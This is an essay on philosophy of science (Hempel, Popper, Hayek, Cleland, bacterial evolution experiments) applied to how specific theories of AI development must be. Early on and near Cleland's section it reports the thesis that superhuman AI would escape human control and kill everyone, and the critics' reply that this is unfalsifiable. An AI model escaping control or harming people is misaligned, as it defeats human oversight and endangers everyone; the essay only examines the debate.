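# Must a Theory of AI Development Predict Specific Forms, or Only Explain Tendencies?

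## What is the difference between predicting a form and explaining a tendency?

Several writers have proposed general theories of why artificial intelligence (AI) changes as it does, but they disagree about how much such a theory must predict. Some hold that a theory can establish where AI development leads without specifying the path it takes. Others answer that nobody can check a theory that doesn't specify the path.

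The best-known dispute of this kind concerns catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built by present methods would escape human control and kill everyone. They do not claim to know how. In *Resources for Part II*, a companion page to the book, they write that an outcome is often easier to predict than the pathway, because many paths lead to the same outcome. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that anyone could test on earlier ones. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work their critics call dangerous, so they have a stake in the dispute. Theories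 of progress, such as the claim that more computing power yields better models, raise the same difficulty, though the debate about them is calmer.

### The basic terms

A *theory* is a general account of why something happens. For example, the theory of rust is that iron combines with oxygen in the presence of water. A *theory of AI development* is a general account of why AI systems, or the industry that builds them, change as they do, and it may cover progress, risk or both. A *tendency* is a direction in which a process moves because of a stated cause, unless something counteracts it. It follows from the theory of rust that an iron gate left in the rain will rust unless its owner paints it. A *specific form* is a particular outcome, such as a patch of rust under the gate's lower hinge. In biology, a species is a specific form. In AI, an ability that appears in a given model is a specific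 form, as is an event with a date.

If a neighbour says in May that the hinge on a gate will break by Christmas, she is making a *point prediction*, an advance statement that a particular outcome will occur or that a quantity will have a given value. If she says only that unpainted gates on this coast will rust first where water collects, she is making a *pattern prediction*, an advance statement that a certain kind of outcome will appear under stated conditions, without specifying the instance. The second term comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who, according to *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, counted evolutionary biology among the sciences of complex things that can seldom offer more than pattern predictions.

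*Retrodiction* means deriving from a theory something that has already happened. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* gives the example of a meteorologist, who can't forecast the weather in fine detail for long but can explain last week's weather from the starting conditions and the laws of physics. Other claims about the past are riskier. A biologist who knows which features of ants developed late can infer that a certain transitional form must have existed and will turn up as a fossil. If it does, the essay counts this as a genuine prediction, although the ant died long ago. Whether the theorist already knew of the event matters more than whether it lies in the past.

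A theory is *falsifiable* if some possible observation could show it to be wrong, a property that the philosopher Karl Popper made the mark of science. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that magnets affect all ferrous metals, a claim that a single unaffected ferrous metal would refute. A theory has more *empirical content* the more possible observations it rules out. "It will rain on Saturday" rules out a dry Saturday. "It will rain on Saturday between two and three" also rules out a Saturday when it rains only at other times. "It will rain on Saturday or it won't" rules out nothing.

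A more specific forecast is more likely to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares give this reason for declining to predict a path. Each step in a story may look plausible, but the whole story soon becomes very improbable as steps are added. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Leaving out the steps makes a claim less likely to be wrong, but the critics distrust this approach because it also removes opportunities for observers to show that the claim is false.

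### Three questions that people run together

A theory's ability to explain, its ability to predict, and the reasons for believing it are separate matters. A falling barometer can be used to predict a storm but does not explain it, while an account of last week's weather explains the storm but may have come too late to predict it. Not everyone separates explanation from prediction. Hayek treated them as two aspects of the same thing, and on one classical model an explanation is a deduction from laws and starting conditions, so a prediction differs only in that the event has not happened yet.

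The third question is the easiest to overlook, because a theory can explain a fact, if true, and still deserve no belief. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Generosity would explain the cookies, and so would a plot to poison everyone. But the cookies alone do not support the poisoning theory, and nobody should take it seriously without some specific sign of murderous intent. Successful prediction does not guarantee that a theory deserves belief either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought it easy to find evidence for almost any theory, and gave credit only for "risky" predictions, ones that might well have turned out false.

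Much of the dispute over AI looks different once we separate what a theory explains from whether we have reason to believe it. Barnett and colleagues want some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, though their complaint that the two only ever explain data after the fact sounds like a demand for forecasts. They grant that it would be unreasonable to require direct evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. Testable claims about present systems are the obvious alternative. A defender who replies that evolutionary biology explains adaptation without forecasting species has shown only that a theory can explain without such forecasts. The critics still need a reason to believe this theory, and biologists can support theirs with evidence that doesn't involve forecasting species.

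### How developers make today's models

The AI example below relies on some knowledge of how language models are trained. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, which are random at first. The network processes text and predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure called gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have made the correct continuation more probable, and adjusts the parameter a little in that direction. The process repeats until, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes it, the model reliably gives intelligent outputs. The average error of the predictions is called the *loss*, and the total amount of arithmetic used in training is called the *computation*,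 or compute.

A second round of training shapes the model's behaviour. People, or models standing in for them, judge its answers, and the same kind of small adjustment makes approved answers more likely. For tasks such as programming, developers can also reward the model when its answer passes an automatic check. In both rounds, developers choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of success. They do not directly specify the resulting abilities or inclinations, and they discover many of these only by testing the finished model. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Barnett and colleagues about whether training on outward behaviour gives a model the aims its developers intended.

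### One claim at four levels of detail

Take the idea that AI improves when developers spend more computation on it. Someone who holds it can commit to more or less.

| Level | Claim | What the claim rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models improve with more computation | Far more computation and no better model | How fast they improve, and at what |
| 2 | Average error falls along a fitted curve | A measured error well off the curve, above or below | Which abilities come with a given error |
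| 3 | A given ability appears at a given scale | A model of that scale without the ability | Whether anyone builds such a model, and when |
| 4 | A named model has the ability by a given date | The date passing without it | All other models, abilities and dates |

The first claim is weaker than it sounds until someone defines "improve," because a determined defender with hundreds of tests to choose from could nearly always find one on which the larger model did better.

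At the second level the measure is fixed: it is the loss. *Scaling laws* are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that they take a precise form, the power law. In the basic version that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the loss at computation C is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the error above the floor shrinks. With α at 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, ten times the computation removes about a fifth of that excess error, and halving it takes 1,024 times the computation. A laboratory that multiplied its computation by ten and saw the excess fall by half would have contradicted this curve as surely as one that saw no change. The first claim would survive the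 surprise, since the model did improve.

The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, while the third level concerns something much narrower. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects cases from models of the time in which the average fell smoothly while a particular skill appeared abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time below 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. This is possible because any one task contributes very little to the average, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Someone who had predicted the loss curve exactly would still not have known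 from it where arithmetic would appear. These models are old, and the example illustrates the logic of the claims more than the present state of forecasting.

At the fourth level, a forecaster in 2019 might say that OpenAI's next language model will add three-digit numbers correctly at least three times in four by the end of 2020. Her claim could fail because she is wrong about the scale needed for arithmetic, or because the company runs short of money, trains a smaller model or postpones publication. In Popper's terms, the first three claims are conditional predictions ("if X, then Y") about what happens if somebody trains a larger model. The fourth is unconditional ("Y will happen") because it adds that a certain company will do so on time. An observer therefore learns rather little from a missed date about why models improve, unless he can find out which part of the forecast was wrong.

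The levels in the table do not always build on one another. The second includes the first and rules out more, provided "improve" means a lower average error, but this pattern does not continue further down. The 2019 forecaster could be right about arithmetic even if the curve were wrong, and her forecast rules out only one state of affairs, while the curve rules out any result that departs from it, at every scale to which it applies. A claim about a named model and date can therefore have much less content than one that mentions no individual model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a theory of the second kind, a "mechanics" of training that describes coarse aggregate quantities and is to be tested by numerical predictions about them. Critics who demand testable claims are thus asking for content, and predicting specific forms is only one way to provide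 it.

### Tendencies and trends

A *trend* is a line through past data, whereas a tendency has a stated cause. If a child grows six centimetres a year from the age of four to the age of twelve and is then 150 centimetres tall, extending the line puts her above three metres at forty. Anyone who knows why children grow also knows that growth stops, and roughly when. Neither the line nor the data up to the age of twelve shows this.

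Popper distinguished trends from scientific laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in his defence that trends can reverse when the conditions behind them change. A trend also needs an explanation. Popper did not deny that trends are useful. For example, a line fitted to a child's past heights is good enough for choosing next year's school uniform.

By this test, a scaling law alone is closer to a trend than to a tendency. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes give different slopes, and warns against reading it as a universal theorem. It becomes part of a tendency claim when someone adds why the error falls and what would stop it. Part of the explanation is that a network too small for its data cannot represent what the data contain, while one too large for its data has extra parameters that get too little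 training. This lets us predict that increasing network size or data without the other will bring diminishing returns, which we could not conclude from the fitted line alone.

A tendency can also operate where no trend is visible. A painted iron gate may show no rust for twenty years, although iron still tends to rust. A flat record therefore does not by itself refute a theory of tendencies. But theorists can excuse any failed expectation by saying that something counteracted the tendency, if they are free to name that thing afterwards. A chemist names the things that prevent rust, such as paint, zinc and dry air, before anyone inspects the gate. If a bare gate stood in the rain for years without rusting, she would have to explain why.

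## Can a theory explain what it cannot predict?

Someone who explains why a gate rusted mentions the iron, the rain and a law that connects them to rust. Anyone who had known all this beforehand could have predicted the rust. The philosopher Carl Hempel and his co-author Paul Oppenheim thought that scientific explanation generally works this way. If they were right, a theory cannot explain an outcome it could not have predicted, and nobody could defend a theory of AI development by saying that it explains without predicting.

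### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start from a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did, and the column climbs. This account combines particular facts, such as that the tube is glass and the water hot, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. With C for the particular facts, L for the laws and E for a description of the event, the general form is:

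C1, C2, …, Ck and L1, L2, …, Lr; therefore E

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The statement being explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the laws, and the premises must be both testable by experiment or observation and true. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel calls an argument that meets the first three a potential explanation, whether or not its premises are true. He says that even the discarded phlogiston theory offered one for some aspects of combustion. Similarly, a plot to poison the office would explain why a coworker brought in cookies, whether or not there was a plot. An explainer must therefore establish the truth of the premises separately.

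The same scheme describes a prediction, except that we derive E before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, if considered in time, could have served to predict the event. Philosophers call this the *symmetry thesis*. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. If we say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, we have not given enough information to have predicted the accident.

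Hempel valued the link between explanation and prediction partly because it makes explanations testable. The Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli wanted to know why pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet. He proposed that air has weight and pushes the water up the pipe until the column balances the air outside. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so the air should support less than two and a half feet of it, and Torricelli found that it did. Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law then carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in central France, and the column shortened as he climbed, as the theory implied. Torricelli set out to explain a known fact about pumps, but the general laws he used also applied to cases that nobody had yet examined.

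### Scriven's cases and Hempel's replies

The philosopher Michael Scriven's 1959 article in *Science*, "Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory," attacked the symmetry thesis, arguing that we can explain the past satisfactorily even where we cannot predict the future. Stephen Toulmin made a similar argument two years later, observing that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, although many competent scientists credited the theory with great explanatory power.

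Hempel answered by separating the story of evolution from the theory of its mechanisms. The story describes how dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but explains neither event. He thought the theory of mutation and natural selection does not explain why dinosaurs with their particular characteristics appeared. It might help explain their extinction, but only alongside many further hypotheses about their surroundings and competitors. If detailed enough, those hypotheses would also have provided the basis for a probabilistic forecast. On Hempel's view, Toulmin's argument is persuasive because people overestimate how much detail the theory explains.

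Scriven's medical example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people who have had syphilis. If a patient has paresis, we can explain it by pointing to his earlier syphilis. Yet only a small percentage of people with syphilis develop paresis, so beforehand we would have had to predict that he would not get it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition for an event does not, in general, explain the event. Only a ticket holder can win first prize in the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's win by saying he had bought a ticket.

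In other cases, the explainer learns a crucial fact only from the event itself. A man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. His friends may have known that he was jealous, but only the murder shows that he was jealous enough to kill. A bridge collapses, and engineers rule out excessive load and external damage, find evidence of metal fatigue, and conclude that it was severe enough to bring the bridge down. They could not have known this the day before. Hempel replied that his thesis is conditional. It implies only that someone who had known how severe the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse. Since nobody knew, the case does not contradict the thesis.

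Hempel called an explanation *self-evidencing* when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the evidence for its premises. Such explanations need not be circular or weak. Astronomers infer from dark lines in a star's light that its atmosphere contains hydrogen or calcium, and they explain the lines by the presence of these elements. The inference is strong because independent tests support the theory of how atoms absorb light. Hempel conceded that without such tests, the premises of a self-evidencing explanation may be poorly supported. Many explanations of surprising AI results have this structure. An engineer who says that a model learned a skill because its training data contained enough examples may have no evidence of how many is enough except that the model learned the skill.

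### How much of the symmetry survives

Hempel's defence succeeds, but only because his thesis is so modest. If certain premises logically entail an event, anyone who had the premises could have derived the event, which Hempel himself calls almost trivially true. But the premises may not have been available before the event. Scriven's engineers can explain a bridge collapse that they could not have forecast, so a theory may still explain an event that it did not predict. To explain the collapse, however, the engineers need more than a general theory of metal. They must identify the condition that made this bridge fall and have evidence of it.

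Hempel suspected that some hidden susceptibility separates the patients who develop paresis from those who do not. If no such difference exists, rare outcomes have no explanation under his requirement that an explanation show the event was at least probable. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, reports that Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon objected to this consequence because we seem to have good explanations of improbable events.

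An idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Kitcher also sets out, helps resolve the disagreement. To ask why something happened is to ask why it happened rather than something else. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that this was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis when his uninfected brother does not, but not why he has it when most other people with syphilis do not. Similarly, the number of parameters may explain why the largest version of GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers when the small versions could not, but it does not explain why arithmetic, rather than some other skill, appeared at that size.

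The converse of the symmetry thesis, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, has held up less well. Hempel left it open. The falling barometer already counts against it, and Kitcher gives an example in which the prediction is a strict deduction from laws. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the height of the sun and the laws of light, yet the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Scriven says in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences* (1969) that any reliable correlation between events is enough for a prediction, whereas an explanation needs a special kind of connection, such as a causal one.

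Hempel's account of partial explanation bears most directly on the difference between tendencies and specific forms. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* he discusses a slip of the pen that Sigmund Freud made one September, when he wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes. Freud had few patients at the time, and one had said she would arrive on 20 October, so he explained the slip as a wish that the date had already come. If it is a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, then the law and the wish imply that Freud's slip would express the wish in some form, but not that he would write those words in that place. Hempel concludes that Freud explained less than he claimed, and thinks that many accounts in psychoanalysis and history share this fault.

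Whether an explanation is partial depends on what we ask it to explain. If a copper rod is both heated and stretched, the heating is enough to explain why it lengthened, but to explain why it lengthened by a certain amount, we need both causes and a law about their joint effect. Similarly, a theory that implies that AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities of some kind could, if true, fully explain why they acquired some, but not why they acquired those particular ones. Its supporters would be making Freud's mistake if they claimed that it explained each particular ability.

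Few philosophers now defend the symmetry thesis in its original form, but prediction still has a place in the theory of explanation. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas proposes that we treat explanation as a tool that helps us generate new predictions, though she does not revive the thesis. Torricelli's account of the pump would fit her description.

### Laws as tendencies

Hempel notes that even astronomers must assume that nothing, such as an unexpected comet, will disturb Mars when they use the laws of motion and the present state of the solar system to predict where it will be next year. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, whom Hempel and Oppenheim cite as a forerunner of their model, had generalized from such cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). He wrote that we should state causal laws as tendencies, not actual results, because other causes can counteract any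 cause.

Mill had explained the point earlier, in an essay on the method of political economy. The law is that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and a balloon obeys it, since its weight pulls it down while the air pushes it up. The balloon would be an exception only if the law were that all heavy bodies fall to the ground. On Mill's account, when a law seems to hold in ninety-nine cases and fail in one, there are two laws, and both may operate in all hundred cases.

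Mill knew that this limits prediction. He compared the study of human nature with the study of tides. Investigators know how the sun and moon act on the sea, but they cannot state exactly how the wind and the sea bed will change the water level in a given harbour. Their general forecasts are still useful, and Mill counted the study of tides as a science, though an inexact one.

The words "unless counteracted" can excuse any failure if a theorist can decide afterwards what the counteracting cause was. The chemist avoids this by naming paint and zinc beforehand. When that isn't possible, a theorist can still propose a specific cause that others can look for. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, attributed the deviation to an unseen planet and calculated its position. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune about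 one degree from there. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever confirmed the second planet, Vulcan. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the irregularity with a new theory of gravity.

Le Verrier proposed Neptune and Vulcan only after forecasts of other planets' orbits had failed. This was legitimate because he said roughly how massive each planet was and where it should be, so other people could look for it. Their failure to find Vulcan counted against his explanation and, in the end, against Newton's theory of gravity. Someone who says that AI would have shown a certain tendency but for commercial pressure or safety training should likewise be able to say where else that pressure or training ought to have left effects.

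### Popper changes his mind

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that a law is a universal statement that applies wherever its conditions hold, whereas a statement about a trend reports that something moved in a certain direction at a certain time and place. Life on Earth has evolved only once, so we can describe its course but cannot test a supposed law of that course on other cases. Popper accused the thinkers he called historicists, who claimed to have found the laws of history, of forgetting that trends depend on particular conditions.

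The development of AI is also a single historical process. By Popper's standard, a general account of it only describes it unless the account relies on laws that also hold elsewhere, such as laws about competition between firms or about how networks learn. Investigators can test such laws in other industries or on small networks, even though they can observe the whole process only once.

In his intellectual autobiography, published in 1974 and as the book *Unended Quest* in 1976, Popper called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable scientific theory, a judgment that later embarrassed him. He imagined explorers finding life on Mars that consisted of only three species of bacteria. Darwinians would not consider their theory refuted. They would say that only these three forms were well enough adapted to survive, and they would say something similar if there were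 one species or none. Popper inferred that Darwinism does not really predict that life will become varied, and therefore cannot really explain why it did. This inference assumes the symmetry thesis. He still thought the theory invaluable because it suggests detailed explanations that scientists can test, such as how bacteria become resistant to penicillin.

Popper withdrew the charge in a 1977 lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, published the next year as *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind*. He had thought the theory close to a tautology, because "the fittest survive" is true by definition if "the fittest" means whichever organisms survive. He now accepted that biologists can formulate the theory so that it is testable. Its strongest form, the claim that natural selection alone accounts for every feature of living things, is even false, because some features arose in other ways.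 He still thought severe tests of the theory were harder to find than severe tests of comparable theories in physics or chemistry.

Popper changed his mind about Darwin's theory because biologists could state it precisely enough for it to fail a test, and could observe selection happening, as in moth populations that grew darker in polluted districts. He did not conclude that an untestable theory can be scientific, so his recantation does not help everyone who compares a theory with Darwin's.

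### Hayek's pattern predictions

Hayek addressed the same difficulty in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, which he contributed to a volume in Popper's honour in 1964. He begins with algebra, where an equation with unknown values defines a class of patterns and filling in the values picks out one member. A prediction can specify the class without specifying the member. If Hayek tells a visitor that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders, the visitor can easily check whether he is right, even without knowing the size, colour or arrangement of the shapes beforehand. A plain red rug would refute the prediction.

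In Hayek's view, scientists must sometimes be content with predicting a pattern because they lack the data to predict specifics. Economists can write equations that relate the prices and quantities of all goods, and could calculate every price if they had all the data. But Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of this approach, already thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could obtain them. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) explains why averages don't solve the problem. They work where only the relative frequency of each kind of element matters, but the outcome in a market also depends on how the individual elements are connected, so precise predictions would require full information about each of them. He compares this with a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. If we knew each player's attention and physical condition at every moment, we could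 probably predict the result. We can't know this, but anyone who knows the rules can say what sorts of moves to expect.

Hayek's model case is evolution by natural selection. In his account, where organisms reproduce with heritable variations and the better-adapted variants survive more often, a great variety of adapted structures will appear in time. The theory does not predict which structures will appear, and it does not depend on any single application. If biologists had found that humans and apes did not share a recent ancestor and had come to resemble each other from separate beginnings, they would have revised the family tree and kept the theory.

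Many theories could survive such revisions, so Hayek has to show that this one still rules something out. Its empirical content, he writes, "consists in what it forbids." Biologists would consider the theory refuted if horses suddenly began to bear winged foals, or if cutting a hind paw off successive generations of dogs led to puppies born without that paw. He adds that the range of organisms the theory permits looks enormous only because we fail to imagine how many more it excludes.

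His example of winged foals gives little reason to prefer Darwin's theory to common sense, because horse breeders who had never heard of Darwin did not expect them either. The dogs are a better test, because many nineteenth-century naturalists believed that offspring could inherit changes their parents acquired during life. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann cut off the tails of several generations of mice, and their young still had tails. But Darwin himself allowed for some inheritance of acquired characteristics. The prohibition on such inheritance comes from an account of heredity that later biologists joined to natural selection, not from the bare idea of variation and selection. A pattern theory rules out more when someone specifies its mechanism, which matters for any theory of AI development that refers to "selection" without saying what varies and what does the selecting.

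Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes Hayek as saying that it is "undoubtedly a drawback" to work with theories that only highly complex statements can refute, because such theories permit anything simpler. He thought scientists should make their theories as falsifiable as possible, but accept that theories in complex fields will be less falsifiable. In his Nobel lecture, he also admits that complexity makes explanations especially difficult to test, and bad theories therefore difficult to eliminate.

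The lecture shows how this can go wrong. Hayek holds that unemployment arises when prices and wages depart from the structure that would match the supply of labour to demand. He concedes that economists can neither measure these departures nor test the theory statistically, and that the rival theory, which ties employment to total spending, has strong quantitative evidence in its favour. He still rejects the rival and calls his own account the "correct explanation." He says that a general rise in wages that caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant would refute it. But if critics must wait for a case that pure, the theory may survive for a long time even if it is false. Hayek wants to protect good theories from unreasonable demands for precision, but his argument also protects bad ones.

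### Missing data or a missing theory

Hayek mostly writes as if scientists had the right equations and lacked only the data. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, the philosopher Scott Scheall finds a second obstacle implicit in Hayek's work. The theory itself may lack some of the variables the outcome depends on, and then no amount of data would make a precise prediction possible. Hayek had made a similar complaint about John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Money* contained no theory of capital. A full explanation of a single social event may need theories from several fields, and some of the necessary knowledge may not belong to any existing field.

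Scheall describes the consequences with a scale from 0 to 1. A precise prediction, which excludes every possible event except one, has degree 1, and a statement without empirical content has degree 0. A complete theory without any data falls somewhere between them, and its degree rises as scientists fill in the values. If we remove variables from the theory one at a time, its predictions lose parts of the pattern, until too few variables remain to predict anything. It is as if Hayek could tell his visitor only that the rug contains some diamonds, and then only that the study contains a rug. The scale does not always give a clear ranking, because a rich theory with few data and a poor theory with many may exclude different events, and it is uncertain which excludes more.

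If a defender of a theory says that a system is too complex to predict and that only the data are missing, she should be able to say which data, and what the theory would predict if she had them. A meteorologist can do this for next month's weather. Someone who relies on scaling laws cannot do it for the abilities of language models, because better measurements would only make the forecast of average error more exact. The unpredictability of language models' arithmetic ability therefore reflects the complexity of neural networks less than the narrow scope of scaling laws.

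### Evidence from traces

Hayek and Popper both looked for what a theory rules out. In a series of papers since 2001, the philosopher Carol Cleland has argued that geologists and palaeontologists often instead accept a hypothesis about the past because it explains the traces they have found better than its rivals do, and that they rely much less on successful predictions.

Her main example is the death of the dinosaurs, for which scientists once proposed many causes, including disease, changes in climate and volcanic eruptions. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that clay from the time of the extinction contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. Other researchers found that quartz grains in the same layer had undergone enormous pressure. Cleland compares such discoveries to a smoking gun,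 because only one of the competing hypotheses explains them. The hypothesis that an impact caused the extinction suggested that there should be a crater, but a failed search would not have refuted it, since movements of the Earth's crust could have destroyed the crater. Geologists identified one in Mexico in 1991.

Cleland explains the difference by an asymmetry in time, an idea she takes from the philosopher David Lewis. An event usually leaves many more traces than anyone needs to infer that it happened. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, lava and a crater, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a small part of this evidence. To predict the eruption, the geologist would need to know nearly all the conditions that led to it, because one missing condition might have prevented it. So, in Cleland's view, scientists can reasonably claim to know what happened even when they could not have predicted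 it.

Cleland's argument helps some theories of AI development more than others. A theorist who wants to explain why a laboratory's model behaved badly last year can examine traces such as training records and earlier versions of the model. If she instead claims that future systems will escape human control, there are no traces to examine, because this hasn't happened. She can then use Cleland's argument only for the parts of her theory that concern present systems, and Barnett and colleagues complain that there are too few such parts.

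Cleland's critics accept that historical sciences can reach well-supported conclusions, but dispute her account of how they do so. Ben Jeffares argued in 2008 that investigators of the past do test hypotheses, because they rely on regularities that connect causes with traces and can check those regularities today. Shocked quartz is evidence of an impact only because physicists know what pressures produce it. Patrick Forber and Eric Griffith proposed in 2011 that support for these conclusions comes less from a single decisive trace than from independent lines of evidence that point to the same event.

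Derek Turner doubts that the past leaves as many traces as Cleland supposes. Natural processes destroy evidence all the time, and scientists often know enough about these processes to conclude that the evidence they need is gone. In 2005 and in a later book, Turner used the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something scientists could probably never recover. In 2010 two teams of palaeontologists examined fossil feathers under electron microscopes, found the remains of structures that had held pigment, and worked out the colours of parts of two dinosaurs.

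## What does evolutionary theory predict, and what does it leave open?

Toulmin was right that nobody had used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, and Hayek had the same feature in mind when he said that the theory predicts only patterns. But biologists predict many other things about evolution, some of them exactly. A poultry farmer who breeds only from heavy birds can work out how heavy the next generation will be with the *breeder's equation*:

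R = h² · S

Here S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the flock's average weight, h² is the share of the variation in weight that parents pass on, and R is the gain in the next generation. If the parents weigh 200 grams more than average and h² is 0.4, their offspring should average about 80 grams heavier than the old flock. The farmer can predict this without knowing which genes are responsible.

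Wortel, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Towards evolutionary predictions*, classify evolutionary forecasts by subject, time horizon and level of detail. They also consider how unlikely the outcome seemed beforehand, much as Popper did. Whether evolution is predictable therefore depends on what we want to know about it. The clearest evidence comes from laboratories where biologists can repeat the same stretch of evolution many times.

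### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain and kept them all under the same conditions. Each population lives in a flask with 10 millilitres of liquid and a little glucose. Every day researchers move a hundredth of the liquid to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, or roughly 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. They can revive these bacteria years later and compare them with their descendants.

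To measure fitness, researchers mix a sample with a reference strain, let both grow for a few days and count the colonies of each, which a genetic marker colours red or white. Fitness is the growth rate of the sample divided by that of the reference strain. This avoids the tautology that worried Popper, since the definition does not guarantee that bacteria will outgrow their ancestors. The bacteria did outgrow them, and the gains came quickly at first and then more slowly.

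Biologists had usually assumed that a population in an unchanging environment would eventually run out of ways to improve. Lenski's group fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for the number of generations, they are:

w = 1 + 0.7007 · t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515 · t + 1)^0.095

Under the upper formula, fitness approaches a ceiling of about 1.7, while under the lower one, a power law, it rises forever at a slowing rate. The two curves are close together over the period they were fitted to, so continuing the experiment was a useful way to tell them apart. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 new contests with nine of the populations, leaving out three that had stopped forming countable colonies or had changed their diet.

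| Generations | Gain expected with a ceiling | Gain expected from the power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

Only the bottom row is strictly a forecast, because both curves used data up to generation 50,000. The ceiling curve clearly failed. The power law did much better, but its prediction was too low. Over both intervals together, the measured gain was 5.1 per cent and the expected gain was 3.9 per cent, a gap a little larger than chance easily explains. In an earlier analysis, the group found that a power law fitted to only the first 20,000 generations accurately forecast the later ones.

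The group also modeled the causes of the trend, which the fitted curve only describes. Their model assumes that bacteria with different useful mutations compete with one another, and that each mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. These assumptions imply a power law, and they also imply that populations with a higher mutation rate should improve faster. Several populations had by then evolved higher mutation rates, and the group found that they did improve faster.

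Fitness gains slow over time in yeast as well as in *E. coli*. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) followed 205 yeast populations in three environments, and most gained fitness rapidly for a few hundred generations and then more slowly. Other results differed from Lenski's. Raised mutation rates became common among the bacteria but not among the yeast, and the yeast showed no sign of the separate lineages that coexist for thousands of generations in some of Lenski's flasks. Lenski's experiment alone could not have shown which of these findings were general.

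### Which mutations, and which new abilities

Fitness rises regularly, but the genetic changes behind it vary a great deal. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) reviews experiments in which several populations adapted to the same challenge. The populations often had mutations in the same genes, or in the same groups of genes that work together, but the mutations themselves were usually different. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes an experiment in which 115 populations of *E. coli* adapted to 42.2°C. Researchers found more than 1,000 mutations, most of which seemed to affect just two of the cell's systems.

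A forecast can sometimes be reliable even when it names the exact mutation. Wortel and colleagues cite a study of 20 patients with HIV who took a single drug, 3TC. In 19 of them, the virus became resistant within three months through the same change in the same gene. The drug selected strongly for resistance, and the virus could gain it through the same mutation in almost every patient. By contrast, many mutations help a bacterium withstand heat, because heat can affect it in many places. How predictable a detail is depends on how many ways there are to meet the challenge, and a biologist has to find that out separately for each challenge.

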